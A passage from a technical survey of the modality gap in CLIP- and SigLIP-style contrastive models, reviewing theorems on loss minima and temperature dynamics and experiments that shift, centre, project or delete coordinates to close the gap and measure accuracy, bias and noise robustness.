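Earlier work reached a similar answer for small datasets. As Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, if the space has more dimensions than there are pairs, the best arrangement again places the image and text embeddings of each pair at the same point, with all pairs equally far from one another. They point out that neither case resembles practice. SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, has about 1,000 dimensions and was trained on about 10 billion pairs.

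A simple family of arrangements shows what a gap costs. Suppose the images and texts differ by a fixed shift along one coordinate:

$$x_i=\big(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u_i,\ \gamma\big),\qquad y_i=\big(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v_i,\ -\gamma\big).$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length 1, and the gap is 2γ long if they have the same average. The similarities are

$$x_i\cdot y_j=(1-\gamma^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j-\gamma^2.$$

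The last term is the same for every image and text, so it cancels in the softmax. The factor $1-\gamma^2$ shrinks the differences between similarities, which is equivalent to raising the temperature to $\tau/(1-\gamma^2)$. With CLIP's gap of 0.82, a temperature of 0.01 acts like 0.012. When every image's own caption already ranks first, a higher temperature increases the loss, so the arrangement without a gap is better.

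Having no gap is only slightly better, though. If a caption leads its only close competitor by 0.10 when there is no gap, the penalty at a temperature of 0.01 is 0.00005, compared with 0.00024 when the gap is 0.82. Lowering the temperature by a sixth would remove this difference.

### The minimum with a trainable temperature

CLIP and SigLIP both learn their temperature, and this changes which arrangements are best. Bangachev and colleagues worked out the consequences for SigLIP's sigmoid loss, which treats every cell of the similarity table as a separate yes-or-no question: does this caption belong to this image? With a threshold c, the loss is

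$$\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-(x_i\cdot y_i-c)/\tau}\big)+\sum_{i\ne j}\log\big(1+e^{(x_i\cdot y_j-c)/\tau}\big).$$

Training adjusts both τ and c. The loss can come arbitrarily close to zero if one threshold separates all the matches from all the mismatches, with some margin m > 0 on each side:

$$x_i\cdot y_i\ge c+m,\qquad x_i\cdot y_j\le c-m\quad(i\ne j).$$

Under these conditions, no exponent is larger than −m/τ, so every term in the loss approaches zero as the temperature does. Conversely, if some mismatched pair is more similar than some matching pair, any threshold puts at least one of the two on the wrong side, which adds at least log 2 to the loss.

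The invented batch of a dog, a bicycle and a harbour satisfies the condition. The lowest similarity for a matching pair is 0.28 and the highest for a mismatched pair is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.265 separates them with a margin of 0.015 on either side. The sigmoid loss can therefore fall to zero without any photo moving closer to its caption. The softmax loss has a looser condition because each image can have its own threshold.

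The shift in the previous subsection can add a gap to any arrangement that meets these conditions without one. It multiplies every margin by $1-\gamma^2$, so a gap of 0.82 reduces each margin by 17 per cent and the loss can still reach zero. A trainable temperature thus allows a very large family of best arrangements instead of one, some with gaps and some without. CLIP's temperature can't go below 0.01, so the fixed-temperature result applies once training reaches that limit, but by then closing the gap would reduce the loss very little.

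Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the softmax loss unchanged, but it changes the sigmoid loss unless the threshold moves too. Earlier work that Bangachev and colleagues build on studied the sigmoid loss with a fixed temperature and threshold and at least as many dimensions as pairs. In most cases, the loss is then lowest either when matched pairs coincide perfectly or when all the images are at one pole and all the texts are at the other. The second outcome makes sense because mismatches vastly outnumber matches, so moving all the images away from all the texts can classify most image-text combinations correctly.

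Bangachev and colleagues also prove that some zero-loss arrangements must have separate modalities. Suppose every matching pair has a positive cosine similarity, every mismatched pair has a negative one, and there are at least d + 2 pairs in d dimensions. Then a flat boundary through the origin separates all the images from all but at most d of the texts. With SigLIP2's dimension and number of pairs, at most about one text in ten million would be an exception.

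The proof first shows that some direction h has a positive dot product with every image. The negative of text j has a positive dot product with every image except possibly its partner. Any d + 1 images leave out at least one pair, and the negative of that pair's text has a positive dot product with all d + 1 of them. Helly's theorem says that if every d + 1 of a collection of convex sets share a point, they all do, so a single h exists for all the images. The proof then shows that h can be a sum of at most d images with positive weights. Every text whose partner is not among those images has a negative dot product with each of them, and hence with h.

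Released models don't meet this theorem's condition. The theorem requires nearly all cosines between images and captions to be negative, but Hessel and colleagues saw no negative ones in CLIP ViT-B/32. For eight SigLIP models on ImageNet, Bangachev and colleagues report that the 95th percentile of cosines for mismatched pairs ranged from 0.012 to 0.049, so at least 5 per cent of these cosines were positive in each model. The average cosine for mismatched pairs was slightly negative in all eight, but the theorem concerns every pair. A flat boundary still separated the images and texts perfectly in all eight models. The theorem shows that this separation can be compatible with perfect retrieval, but it does not explain why it occurs in these models.

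### Errors that training cannot remove

All these results assume that the encoders can match every pair. Mager and colleagues consider what happens if some errors are unavoidable. Near zero temperature, as in Wang and Liu's limit, an image adds to the loss only if another caption is more similar to it than its own caption is. The amount it adds is proportional to the difference in similarity between the most similar caption and its own. Moving all of the image's similarities towards their average reduces this difference without changing the ranking, so it lowers the loss.

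At an ordinary temperature there is a trade-off, because narrowing the distances also makes the correct predictions less confident. Suppose each image has one serious rival caption, and the model favours the wrong one of the two in a share p of cases, always by the same lead. The loss is lowest when that lead is

$$\tau\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At a temperature of 0.01, the best lead is 0.046 if the model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and 0.022 if it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. This agrees with the narrow range of similarities that Mager and colleagues found in their digit models at low temperature.

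A narrow range of similarities doesn't imply a gap. If they all lie near 0.9, the images and texts can form a single tight bunch. If they lie near 0.2, the two sets may be far apart, but they may also share one wide cone, since random vectors in a high-dimensional cone can have nearly equal cosines of 0.2. The softmax loss doesn't depend on the average similarity. Mager and colleagues infer separate clusters from the narrow range by adding that matches still tend towards 1 and mismatches towards 0, which would place the average somewhere in between. This sketch is plausible, but the separation doesn't follow from the limit.

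### Cones and hyperplanes

Yi and colleagues keep the fixed temperature and restrict where the embeddings can go. They first confine each modality to a cone, modelled as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the sphere with a centre and a fixed width. They then assume that one matching pair lies exactly at the two centres and calculate its share of the loss. This share depends only on the angle between the centres, and they prove that it is lowest when the angle is zero, whatever the widths. When the centres are apart, captions on the near side of the text cone can be closer to the central image than its own caption is, which cannot happen when the centres coincide.

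They conclude that the cone effect does not cause the gap. However, they prove only that the best arrangement can have no gap despite the cones. The proof does not address whether training can reach that arrangement from two separate cones.

Their next restriction is based on dimensional collapse. They found that CLIP's image and text embeddings have no variance in some directions after mean-centring. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that each modality lies in its own hyperplane through the origin, a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The angle between the two hyperplanes can't fall below some value $\phi_{\min}$. They report that the loss is then lowest when the centres of the two modalities are exactly $\phi_{\min}$ apart.

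A three-dimensional example illustrates why the gap doesn't close where the hyperplanes meet. Each hyperplane is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle, and the two circles cross at two opposite points. The gap can be zero at a crossing, but the circles run in different directions there, so the differences between caption embeddings can't fully match those between image embeddings. Where the circles are farthest apart, they run parallel and the differences can match, but a constant offset remains between the two sets of embeddings. This fits the paper's further claim that in the best arrangement, the modalities share as much information as possible within the overlap, but the pairs can't coincide.

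Yi and colleagues call dimensional collapse the "true origin" of the gap, but their theorem takes the angle between the collapsed hyperplanes as given. Liang and colleagues' average cosines imply that CLIP's mean image and text embeddings are about 72 degrees apart. Explaining this separation would require explaining why the encoders collapsed into hyperplanes at such a steep angle. Losing a dimension also doesn't necessarily create a gap. In a space of 512 dimensions, two distinct hyperplanes through the origin share a 510-dimensional subspace, and encoders that used only that subspace could still give the image and text in every pair the same embedding. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each modality spreads through its whole hyperplane.

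### How a falling temperature slows the closing

Yaras and colleagues study the path that training takes rather than the minimum of the loss. They use the shifted arrangement from the start of this section, where γ sets the length of the gap, and write β for the inverse temperature 1/τ. They assume that the embeddings keep this form throughout training, and that γ, β and the weights follow gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

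In this set-up, training can sharpen the softmax either by raising β or by reducing γ. Let G be the average amount by which the similarity $u_i\cdot v_i$ of a matching pair exceeds the softmax-weighted average over all the candidates. Then

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\beta^2(1-\gamma^2)\,G,\qquad \frac{d\gamma}{dt}=-2\beta\gamma\,G.$$

Early in training, G is negative, so the gap grows. This is because a randomly initialized model's matched pairs are no more similar on average than other pairs, while the softmax gives more weight to the most similar candidates. For a very large dataset, the initial growth rate is at least $4\beta_0\gamma_0$ times a positive number that depends on $\beta_0$, $\gamma_0$ and the number of dimensions.

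The proof assumes that the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ start out evenly spread over the sphere. With a starting gap of 1.19, this would give an average cosine of 0.35 within each modality, about half the value Liang and colleagues measured in untrained transformers. Without an even spread, the change still goes in the same direction, provided that the start is random and matched image and text vectors are no closer together than mismatched ones.

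Once most pairs match, G becomes positive, the gap shrinks and the temperature falls. Dividing one equation by the other removes both G and time:

$$\beta=\beta_0\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_0}{\gamma}}\;e^{(\gamma^2-\gamma_0^2)/4}.$$

Shrinking a small gap to a hundredth of its length therefore goes with a roughly tenfold drop in temperature. But a lower temperature also makes the softmax more confident, which leaves less for training to correct. If every match leads its rivals by at least α, and there are n pairs, then

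$$G\le\alpha(n-1)\,e^{-\beta(1-\gamma^2)\alpha}.$$

Putting the two formulas together bounds the speed at which γ can shrink by a multiple of $\sqrt{\gamma}\,e^{-c/\sqrt{\gamma}}$. The proof then tracks $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which can grow no faster than the logarithm of time. So the gap stays above a curve of the form

$$\frac{\text{constant}}{(\log t)^2}.$$

Along such a curve, cutting the gap to a quarter of its size requires squaring the training time. For example, the gap after 100 million steps would be a quarter of the gap after 10,000.

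The theorem requires the lead α to hold throughout and the starting β to be at least $\log(4(n-1))/(\alpha(1-\gamma_0^2))$. With CLIP's batch size, starting temperature and a starting gap of 1.19, α would have to be at least 1.28. An inequality that Bangachev and colleagues use limits α to about 1 when there are many pairs, so the theorem could apply to CLIP only after the temperature had fallen.

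The formula linking the gap to the temperature also fits CLIP badly. CLIP's temperature fell from 0.07 to 0.01 during training. For that drop and an initial gap of 1.19, the formula predicts a final gap of 0.02, but the measured one is 0.82. Under the formula, a gap of 0.82 would correspond to a temperature of 0.061. The most likely reason is that gradient flow gives γ and β the same step size and treats γ as a free parameter. In a real model, the gap depends on the weights of two large networks, and common optimisers such as Adam scale each parameter's steps separately.

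In the 10,000-step run by Yaras and colleagues, the gap plotted against −1/(log t)² is nearly straight once it starts to shrink, but many slow curves would look straight over that range. Changing how the model stores its temperature parameter, β, is a sharper test of their theory. CLIP stores the logarithm of β. The theory predicts that the gap would close much faster if β grew in proportion to the stored number, as it does at large values under the softplus function. In models trained on MSCOCO, softplus reduced the gap only from 0.294 to 0.284.

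Fixing the temperature had much larger effects, with a gap of 0.122 at a temperature of 0.04, 0.033 at 0.07 and 0.019 at 0.1. In a simplified version of their equations with a fixed temperature, the gap closes exponentially at a rate proportional to $\beta e^{-\beta}$, which is negligible when β is 100. Their explanation therefore does not require a learned temperature. Learning matters because it lowers the temperature, and a temperature that is low from the start has the same effect, as in Mager and colleagues' digit models. These experiments are much stronger evidence for the role of low temperature than for the specific closing rate.

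### Attraction minus repulsion

Yaras and colleagues assume that the gap runs at right angles to the variation within each modality. Chowers and colleagues try to derive this from training. Their version of the loss uses squared distances, which on the sphere is the same as using cosines with half the temperature. Write $q_{ki}$ for the probability that image k gives to text i, and $r_{ki}$ for the probability that text i gives to image k. Gradient descent then moves text i in proportion to

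$$(x_i-y_i)-\sum_k\frac{q_{ki}+r_{ki}}{2}\,(x_k-y_i).$$

The first part pulls the text towards its own image, and the second pushes it away from all the images, including its own. For text i, the r's add up to 1 and the q's add up to $S_i$, the total probability that the text receives from all the images. $S_i$ averages exactly 1 over the texts, but it can be higher or lower for individual texts.

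Now suppose that each modality forms a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart. From any text, all the images lie in nearly the same direction, along the vector $\vec g=\mu_x-\mu_y$ between the means. The attraction and repulsion mostly cancel, leaving a step of about $\tfrac12(1-S_i)\,\vec g$. A text that receives more than its share of probability moves away from the images, and one that receives less moves towards them. Expanding the softmax around the means gives

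$$S_i\approx1+\frac{2}{\tau}\,\vec g\cdot(y_i-\mu_y),$$

so the texts nearest the images receive the most. They retreat while the farthest ones advance, and the cluster flattens along the gap. Since $1-S_i$ averages zero, the cluster as a whole hardly moves, and the gap stays about as long as it was.

The theorem assumes that the distance between the means is much larger than the size of the clusters, which is only loosely true of untrained CLIP models. The squared gap must also be large relative to the temperature, or the pull of each text toward its paired image becomes comparable to the flattening effect.

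The second theorem covers what happens after the flattening. Suppose that along some direction every image has the same coordinate a and every text has the same coordinate b. The step along that direction is then $\tfrac12(a-b)(1-S_i)$, which is zero if every $S_i$ is 1. In that case the rows and columns of the table of probabilities all add up to 1, and Chowers and colleagues call the table doubly stochastic. The table can reach this state if nearly all of each image's probability falls on a different caption. If it stays doubly stochastic from then on, descent aligns the pairs in every other direction but leaves a and b unchanged. All the pairs end up separated by the same vector, which is orthogonal to the variation within each modality. This would account for the nearly orthogonal gaps in released models, though the separation varies between CLIP's pairs much more than the theorem predicts.

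The calculation lets the points move freely in all directions, but CLIP's embeddings must keep length 1. This constraint restores some of the pull between the modalities, because a smaller offset leaves more length for the coordinates that distinguish the pairs. On the sphere, the gap keeps closing even when the table becomes doubly stochastic. Its speed follows Yaras and colleagues' equation and depends on how far the matches exceed the softmax average.

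With one rival that trails by m, this speed is proportional to

$$\frac{m/\tau}{1+e^{m/\tau}}.$$

For a lead of 0.2, the value is 0.09 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.00000004 at 0.01. At low temperature, the pull on the sphere therefore becomes negligible once the pairs match, though it never quite disappears, and the two analyses agree in practice.

### Points that move freely

Chowers and colleagues checked their theory in simulations without encoders, where gradient descent updates each embedding directly. In one, they put 1,000 embeddings per modality in two tight clusters at opposite poles of the sphere, with equal variance in every direction before scaling. The loss came close to zero, but a constant gap orthogonal to both sets of embeddings remained. In another, with 500 pairs in 64 dimensions and a starting gap of 1.8, all $S_i$ values moved towards 1 during training, as the second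 theorem requires. They were not close to 1 at the start, so the theorem applies only to the later part of training.

In the dispute over dimensional collapse, Chowers and colleagues argue that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. The clusters in these simulations started with variance in every direction and still kept a gap. The researchers also started two sets of points on parallel lines, with no variance along the gap. The points near the middle of each line received more than their share of probability, so they moved away from the other line. The lines bent, and the two sets ended up perfectly aligned.

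Chowers and colleagues' claim is compatible with Yi and colleagues' because the two concern collapse under different conditions. Chowers and colleagues are answering an earlier hypothesis by Zhang, Sui and Yeung, which ties the gap to collapse in the initial embeddings. Their parallel-lines example shows that a collapsed start need not lead to a gap, because training can undo the collapse. Yi and colleagues' theorem describes the best arrangement for encoders permanently confined to two hyperplanes, where training cannot undo it. In Chowers and colleagues' own account, training also produces a collapse when the clusters start far apart, since the variance along the gap disappears early in training. On the evidence so far, it is better to describe the collapse as a result of this process than as the "true origin" of the gap, because that explains where the collapse comes from.

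The simulations also support the role of temperature, since the gap closed during training at temperatures of 1 and above, even when it began orthogonal to both sets. Chowers and colleagues suggest that the table of probabilities may not stay doubly stochastic at these temperatures. The remaining pull on the sphere offers another reason, since it is much stronger when the softmax probabilities are more evenly spread.

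When the two sets started with no gap, they stayed together at every temperature tested. Yaras and colleagues' equation gives the same result, because the change in γ is proportional to γ. But the equation also implies that even a tiny gap grows early in training, when most pairs are mismatched.

Unlike the free points, the embeddings from real encoders separated after starting together, both in Liang and colleagues' corrected models and in Mager and colleagues' digit encoders. An encoder uses the same weights for every input, so one update can move all its embeddings in the same direction, whereas the free points move individually. The free points can also match every pair, which the digit encoders could not always do. The loss can preserve a gap between free points, but these simulations give no sign that it opens one unless the encoders or the data contribute.

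## What happens to rankings, accuracy and robustness when the gap is closed

A wide gap between image and text embeddings may not change which caption an image matches best, but it can put the wrong item first. A small example with invented four-dimensional embeddings shows both outcomes. The first two coordinates describe the subject (dog or cat), the third is large only for texts, and the fourth is large only for images.

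| Item | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "dog" | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) |
| "cat" | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Dog photo | (0.48, 0.36, 0, 0.8) |
| Cat photo | (0.36, 0.48, 0, 0.8) |

The dog photo has a similarity of 0.288 with "dog" and 0.216 with "cat", so zero-shot classification labels it correctly. The last two coordinates add nothing to either number, because the photo has a zero in one and the words have a zero in the other. But the two words have a similarity of 0.64, so a search for "dog" in a collection of both texts and images ranks the text "cat" above the dog photo.

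Suppose the candidates also include a text anchor for the word "picture", with the embedding (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). It has no dog or cat content, but it lies partway towards the images. Its similarity with either photo is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The word "dog" can reach at most 0.36 with any photo of this kind, even one with no cat content, so "picture" always ranks higher. An offset can change the ranking only if it adds different amounts to the candidates' scores.

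### When a shift preserves the ranking

Chowers and colleagues prove that a certain kind of shift can't change an image's nearest text. Let x be an image and $y_j$ the candidate texts. Choose a vector v at right angles to every difference between two texts, so that $v\cdot y_j$ equals the same number c for all of them. If every text moves by αv, the new squared distances are

$$\|x-y_j-\alpha v\|^2=\|x-y_j\|^2-2\alpha\,v\cdot x+2\alpha c+\alpha^2\|v\|^2.$$

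Only the first term on the right depends on j, so the order of the texts stays the same for any α, whether the shift closes the gap or widens it.

Scaling the shifted text embeddings back to length 1 doesn't affect this result, because they all have the same length and scaling divides every score by the same number. If v is only roughly at right angles to the differences, the lengths differ, so scaling divides the scores by different numbers and can change their order.

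In the example, the average photo minus the average of "dog" and "cat" is (0.12, 0.12, −0.8, 0.8), which is at right angles to the difference between the two words. Moving both words by this vector raises their similarities with the dog photo to 1.029 and 0.957, so "dog" still leads by 0.072. Scaling reduces the two scores to 0.950 and 0.883. The word "picture" doesn't meet the condition. After the same move, its score of 1.221 is still the highest, but its length is now 1.41. Scaling therefore reduces its score to 0.866, below both other words. Scaling corrects an error here, but with other numbers it could create one.

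The theorem guarantees unchanged rankings in only one direction of search. If the shifted texts are the queries and the photos are the candidates, photo i's score changes by $\alpha\,v\cdot x_i$, which can differ from photo to photo. Preserving rankings in both directions requires a vector at right angles to the variation in both modalities, and CLIP's gap vector meets that condition only approximately.

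### Searching texts and images together

In CLIP, the average cosine similarity between two texts is 0.51, while measurements by Liang and colleagues imply an average of about 0.15 between an image and a text. For a text query, an unrelated text therefore scores about 0.36 higher on average than an unrelated image. Even matching images rarely score above 0.4, so a random caption typically ranks above the matching image.

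Mean-centring removes this head start. Subtracting each modality's mean from its embeddings makes the average similarity zero, both between two texts and between a text and an image. In the example, "dog" becomes (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0), "cat" becomes (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0), and the dog photo becomes (0.06, −0.06, 0, 0). After scaling to unit length, the word "dog" and the dog photo coincide, and "cat" points in the opposite direction. Real data won't match this exactly, because the perfect match depends on having only two items in each modality.

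As a rough calculation for CLIP, suppose an image and its caption have a cosine of 0.30. Centring lowers their dot product to about 0.15 but also shortens both embeddings, so their cosine only falls to about 0.29. With the caption as the query, a random text's score falls from 0.51 to around zero, so the image should rank above most unrelated texts. A close paraphrase of the caption could still rank above the image.

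Centring the images also affects ordinary classification. If $\mu_x$ is the mean image embedding,

$$(x_i-\mu_x)\cdot y_j=x_i\cdot y_j-\mu_x\cdot y_j.$$

The last term is the average similarity of text j to all the images, so centring the images subtracts each text's average score. "Picture" loses its advantage of 0.48 and scores 0 with the dog photo, while "dog" scores 0.036. Centring the texts instead subtracts the same amount from every candidate, so the ranking of texts for an image doesn't change unless scaling follows.

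The correction depends on which images are averaged. In a collection of mostly dog photos, "dog" would correctly have a high average score, and centring would penalise it.

### Sliding CLIP's embeddings

To see how the gap affects accuracy, Liang and colleagues repeated the sliding experiment from their study of the loss, this time measuring zero-shot classification with ViT-B/16. Unlike the comparison of 98 released models, this test changes the gap and keeps the trained encoders fixed. The table compares accuracy at the original gap with accuracy at the best gap they found:

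| Test | Original gap | Best gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 90.81% | wider |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.58% | 67.37% | narrower |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 54.10% | 56.45% | narrower |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.89% | 53.96% | wider |
| Hateful Memes | 58.00 | 58.11 | wider |

The last row gives the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. Only EuroSAT improved by more than one percentage point, and the best direction varied from test to test.

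Picking the best gap after seeing the results guarantees a score at least as good as the original. Schrodi and colleagues point out that the shift improved performance only when Liang and colleagues optimised its length. Liang and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, but they used an ordinary chi-squared test, which doesn't correct for choosing among several gaps. Chowers and colleagues found no consistent direction when they moved only the text embeddings. Some datasets did best with a slightly wider gap and others with the original one.

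Liang and colleagues ran a second test on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race and gender. They gave CLIP ViT-B/32 the 14 combinations of race and gender as possible labels, plus four labels for animals and three for criminals or suspicious people. They then counted how often one of the seven offensive labels came first. The table shows this share for three of the seven racial groups:

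| Gap | Black | White | Middle Eastern | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2.3% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.82 (original) | 1.1% | 15.7% | 6.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.97 | 1.0% | 13.7% | 5.2% | 57.4% |
| 1.29 | 42.4% | 47.8% | 21.0% | 40.8% |

Widening the gap to 0.97 lowered the share of offensive labels in all seven groups. Liang and colleagues report that the wider gap reduced accuracy by 0.0008, but their own accuracy figures of 0.5817 and 0.5739 differ by 0.0078, or about 0.8 percentage points.

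The uneven offset in the worked example may explain why the results vary so much. Before scaling, moving all the images by a multiple of the gap vector changes the score of label j by the same multiple of $\vec g\cdot y_j$, so labels at different positions along the gap gain or lose different amounts. At a gap of 0.07, nearly all the offensive labels were crime-related, while at 1.29 most were animals. The shift seems to act as a crude adjustment to each label's baseline. A gap of 0.97 happened to suit this set of labels, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce bias with others.

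### Higher similarity without higher accuracy

Schrodi and colleagues tested the shift on "ideal words", which are directions that each represent one concept (Trager and colleagues, 2023). To get the ideal word for "green", for example, they average the embeddings of "green" combined with every object in a list, then subtract the average embedding of all the texts. They made "ideal images" in the same way from photographs labelled with both an object and an attribute. They measured how similar the ideal words were to the ideal images, and how well the ideal words classified test photographs.

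| Model and dataset | Cosine before and after the shift | Attribute accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MIT-States | 0.388 → 0.858 | 19.74% → 19.70% | 46.87% → 46.84% |
| CLIP, UT-Zappos | 0.381 → 0.898 | 21.83% → 21.76% | 62.46% → 62.42% |
| SigLIP, MIT-States | 0.456 → 0.858 | 25.81% → 25.73% | 52.54% → 52.66% |
| SigLIP, UT-Zappos | 0.439 → 0.870 | 35.38% → 35.14% | 72.07% → 72.00% |

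Closing the gap roughly doubled the cosines but changed accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points. Much of the increase is expected, because the shift adds the average image embedding to every ideal word. All the words then share a large component with the images, which raises their cosines whatever the words mean but doesn't help distinguish "green" from "red".

### Removing coordinates

A few coordinates carry most of the difference between CLIP's average image and text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues set coordinates to zero one after another, starting with the one whose averages differed most, and rescaled the embeddings to length 1 each time. The gap gradually closed, but performance fell sharply after the first few deletions. It then partly recovered but stayed below its original level.

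An invented example shows how deleting coordinates can change the ranking of captions. The image embedding is (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption is (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and a wrong caption is (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). With all four coordinates, the right caption ranks higher, with a cosine similarity of 0.995 against 0.975 for the wrong one. Deleting the first coordinate changes the similarities to 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption ranks higher. Deleting the second coordinate as well puts the right caption ahead again.

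Both captions have a 5 in the first coordinate, but that coordinate still helps to tell them apart, as well as separating images from texts. Cosine similarity depends on direction, and the right caption points almost entirely along the first coordinate, while the wrong one has more of its length in other coordinates. Such a coordinate can therefore matter for ranking even when its average seems only to mark modality.

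### Rotating and projecting

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* attributes the gap to image and text embeddings being confined to different hyperplanes, and proposes two remedies. Both use the subspace that the hyperplanes share. Under the paper's assumptions, the image and text embeddings in each pair have the same projection onto this subspace and differ only outside it.

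Yi and colleagues prove that rotating one hyperplane onto the other would make paired image and text embeddings coincide, but they note that rotating a high-dimensional hyperplane is complicated in practice. Their second remedy is to project the embeddings onto the shared subspace and scale the projections back to length 1. If the two projections in a pair are equal, they remain equal after scaling.

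The paper's argument that pairs need such a remedy is weaker than it seems, because it shows only that some point on the text hyperplane is closer to an image than the image's own caption is. This causes a ranking error only if another caption lies near that point, and a finite collection of texts may have none there.

For MSCOCO, Yi and colleagues estimated a shared subspace of 212 dimensions. They then kept only 10 of those to reduce estimation errors, and with these the image and text clusters overlapped in a UMAP plot. They also compared projection with the two simpler methods, using CLIP ViT-B/32 for zero-shot classification. The table gives the angle between the average image and text embeddings, followed by accuracy:

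| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7°, 89.00% | 74.2°, 65.23% | 71.0°, 63.34% |
| Shift along the gap | 7.0°, 80.97% | 30.5°, 54.46% | 51.7°, 60.37% |
| Deleting coordinates | 72.5°, 14.91% | 73.2°, 6.44% | 69.7°, 49.50% |
| Projection | 5.4°, 86.43% | 30.4°, 64.51% | 50.4°, 62.45% |

All three methods lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Projection lowered it the least, by 2.57 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on the other two. But it reduced the angle on ImageNet only from 71 to 50 degrees, so that result is weak evidence of what would happen if the gap closed completely. The paper's aim was to reduce the gap as far as possible without harming performance, which may be why so much of it remained.

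Deleting coordinates reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to chance but barely changed the angle. Schrodi and colleagues also saw accuracy drop sharply early on, before they had deleted enough coordinates to close the gap.

Yi and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to images and texts being arranged differently. Their theory assumes that any two images are exactly as similar to each other as their captions are. When that isn't true, images and their captions still differ within the shared subspace, and no rotation or shift of a whole modality can make every pair coincide. Schrodi and colleagues give much the same reason why simple shifts fail, citing their finding that images and texts have different neighbour rankings.

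### Robustness to noise

Chowers and colleagues argue that closing the gap can be useful even when accuracy doesn't change, because it makes the results more robust. They define robustness as the probability that an item's nearest neighbour stays the same after noise is added to the candidates' embeddings. This measures consistency, so a model that always returns the same wrong answer counts as perfectly robust.

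Suppose text j receives noise $\varepsilon_j$. Its squared distance from image x becomes

$$\|x-y_j\|^2-2\,\varepsilon_j\cdot(x-y_j)+\|\varepsilon_j\|^2.$$

If the noise is independent in each coordinate with standard deviation σ, the middle term has a standard deviation of $2\sigma\|x-y_j\|$, so the same noise disturbs the squared distance more when the image and text are farther apart. Moving the texts closer to the images, perpendicular to the texts' variation, reduces this disturbance. By the ranking theorem, this move doesn't change the best text's lead over its rivals in squared distance, so the noise is less likely to change the nearest neighbour.

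The theorem by Chowers and colleagues applies to two captions and noise that does not move the midpoint between them. Such noise can only rotate the boundary between the captions around this midpoint, so the boundary moves more at greater distances from the midpoint. An image far from the midpoint is therefore more likely to end up on the other side of the boundary.

In the worked example, adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 to each coordinate of "dog" and "cat" gives the dog photo the wrong label about 20 per cent of the time. Moving the words by the full gap vector, without scaling them afterwards, reduces this to about 1 per cent. Some errors remain because the photo still doesn't coincide with its word.

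The benefit in CLIP should be smaller. By the earlier estimate, the shared gap accounts for at most 56 per cent of the squared distance between matching pairs. Removing all of it would reduce the disturbance by at most about a third, because the disturbance is proportional to the distance, not its square.

The effect on robustness also depends on how the system compares embeddings. If it ranks texts by their raw dot products with an image $x$, the noise adds $\varepsilon_j\cdot x$ to the score of text $j$ wherever the texts are, so moving them closer to the images doesn't help. It helps only if the system uses distances, or scales the shifted texts to length 1 before taking dot products.

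Chowers and colleagues tested their method on several released models, using zero-shot classification and A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs. They embedded each question together with each of its possible answers and chose the text closest to the photograph. Before closing the gap, they removed the part of the gap vector that lay along the texts' principal components, so that closing the gap would preserve rankings. They added noise to the texts 100 times at each setting and averaged the results.

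Robustness rose steadily as the gap closed and fell as it widened, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. This held for Gaussian noise of several strengths and, on CIFAR-10, for other kinds of noise with independent coordinates. The unchanged accuracy follows from the choice of direction, so it confirms that the method works as designed but isn't separate evidence that the gap is harmless.

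The looser version of their method can close more of the gap because it also allows movement along directions in which the texts vary only slightly. With a threshold of 5 per cent of the variance, they report that accuracy falls by less than 1 per cent on ImageNet and MSCOCO, while robustness improves by up to about 10 per cent.

### Rounding and rephrasing

Quantization is a practical source of noise that rounds the numbers in an embedding to a limited set of values to save storage in large search systems. Chowers and colleagues divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals and rounded both image and text embeddings. Closing the gap before rounding made CLIP models much more robust to it. The range makes this a harsh test because every coordinate of a vector of length 1 lies between −1 and 1, so most of the intervals go unused for the original embeddings.

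Rounding errors don't always average to zero, so they can move the mean embeddings. Chowers and colleagues found that choosing the shift that minimised the gap after rounding worked better than choosing the one that closed the gap before rounding.

Rewording a text is a different kind of disturbance. They note that replacing one caption template with another can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6 per cent. They tried 400 templates on the ImageNet class names and examined how the embeddings changed. The changes were strongly correlated between coordinates, as one would expect when the same new words replace the same opening words in every text. The changes also had a non-zero mean and varied little in the direction of the gap.

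For noise of this kind, moving straight towards the other modality may not be the best choice. If C is the covariance of the noise and z is the image's position relative to the average text, a shift v reduces the disturbance when

$$(z+v)^{\mathsf T}C(z+v)<z^{\mathsf T}Cz.$$

This can favour a direction that leaves much of the gap open.

Chowers and colleagues tested closing the gap on A-OKVQA questions with reworded answers. They replaced each correct answer with one of up to ten alternatives that people had given, and drew three wrong answers at random from the rest of the dataset. Across 500 such draws per question, accuracy rose considerably as the gap closed.

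This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the noise. If the reworded answers had no variation along the shift, the ranking theorem would apply to them too, and closing the gap couldn't change which one was nearest. The improvement must come from variation that remains in that direction. The randomly drawn wrong answers may supply some of it, because they are different texts, not rewordings of the original choices. The experiment is encouraging for this task, but the robustness theorem doesn't explain the improvement.

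### Closing the gap by training

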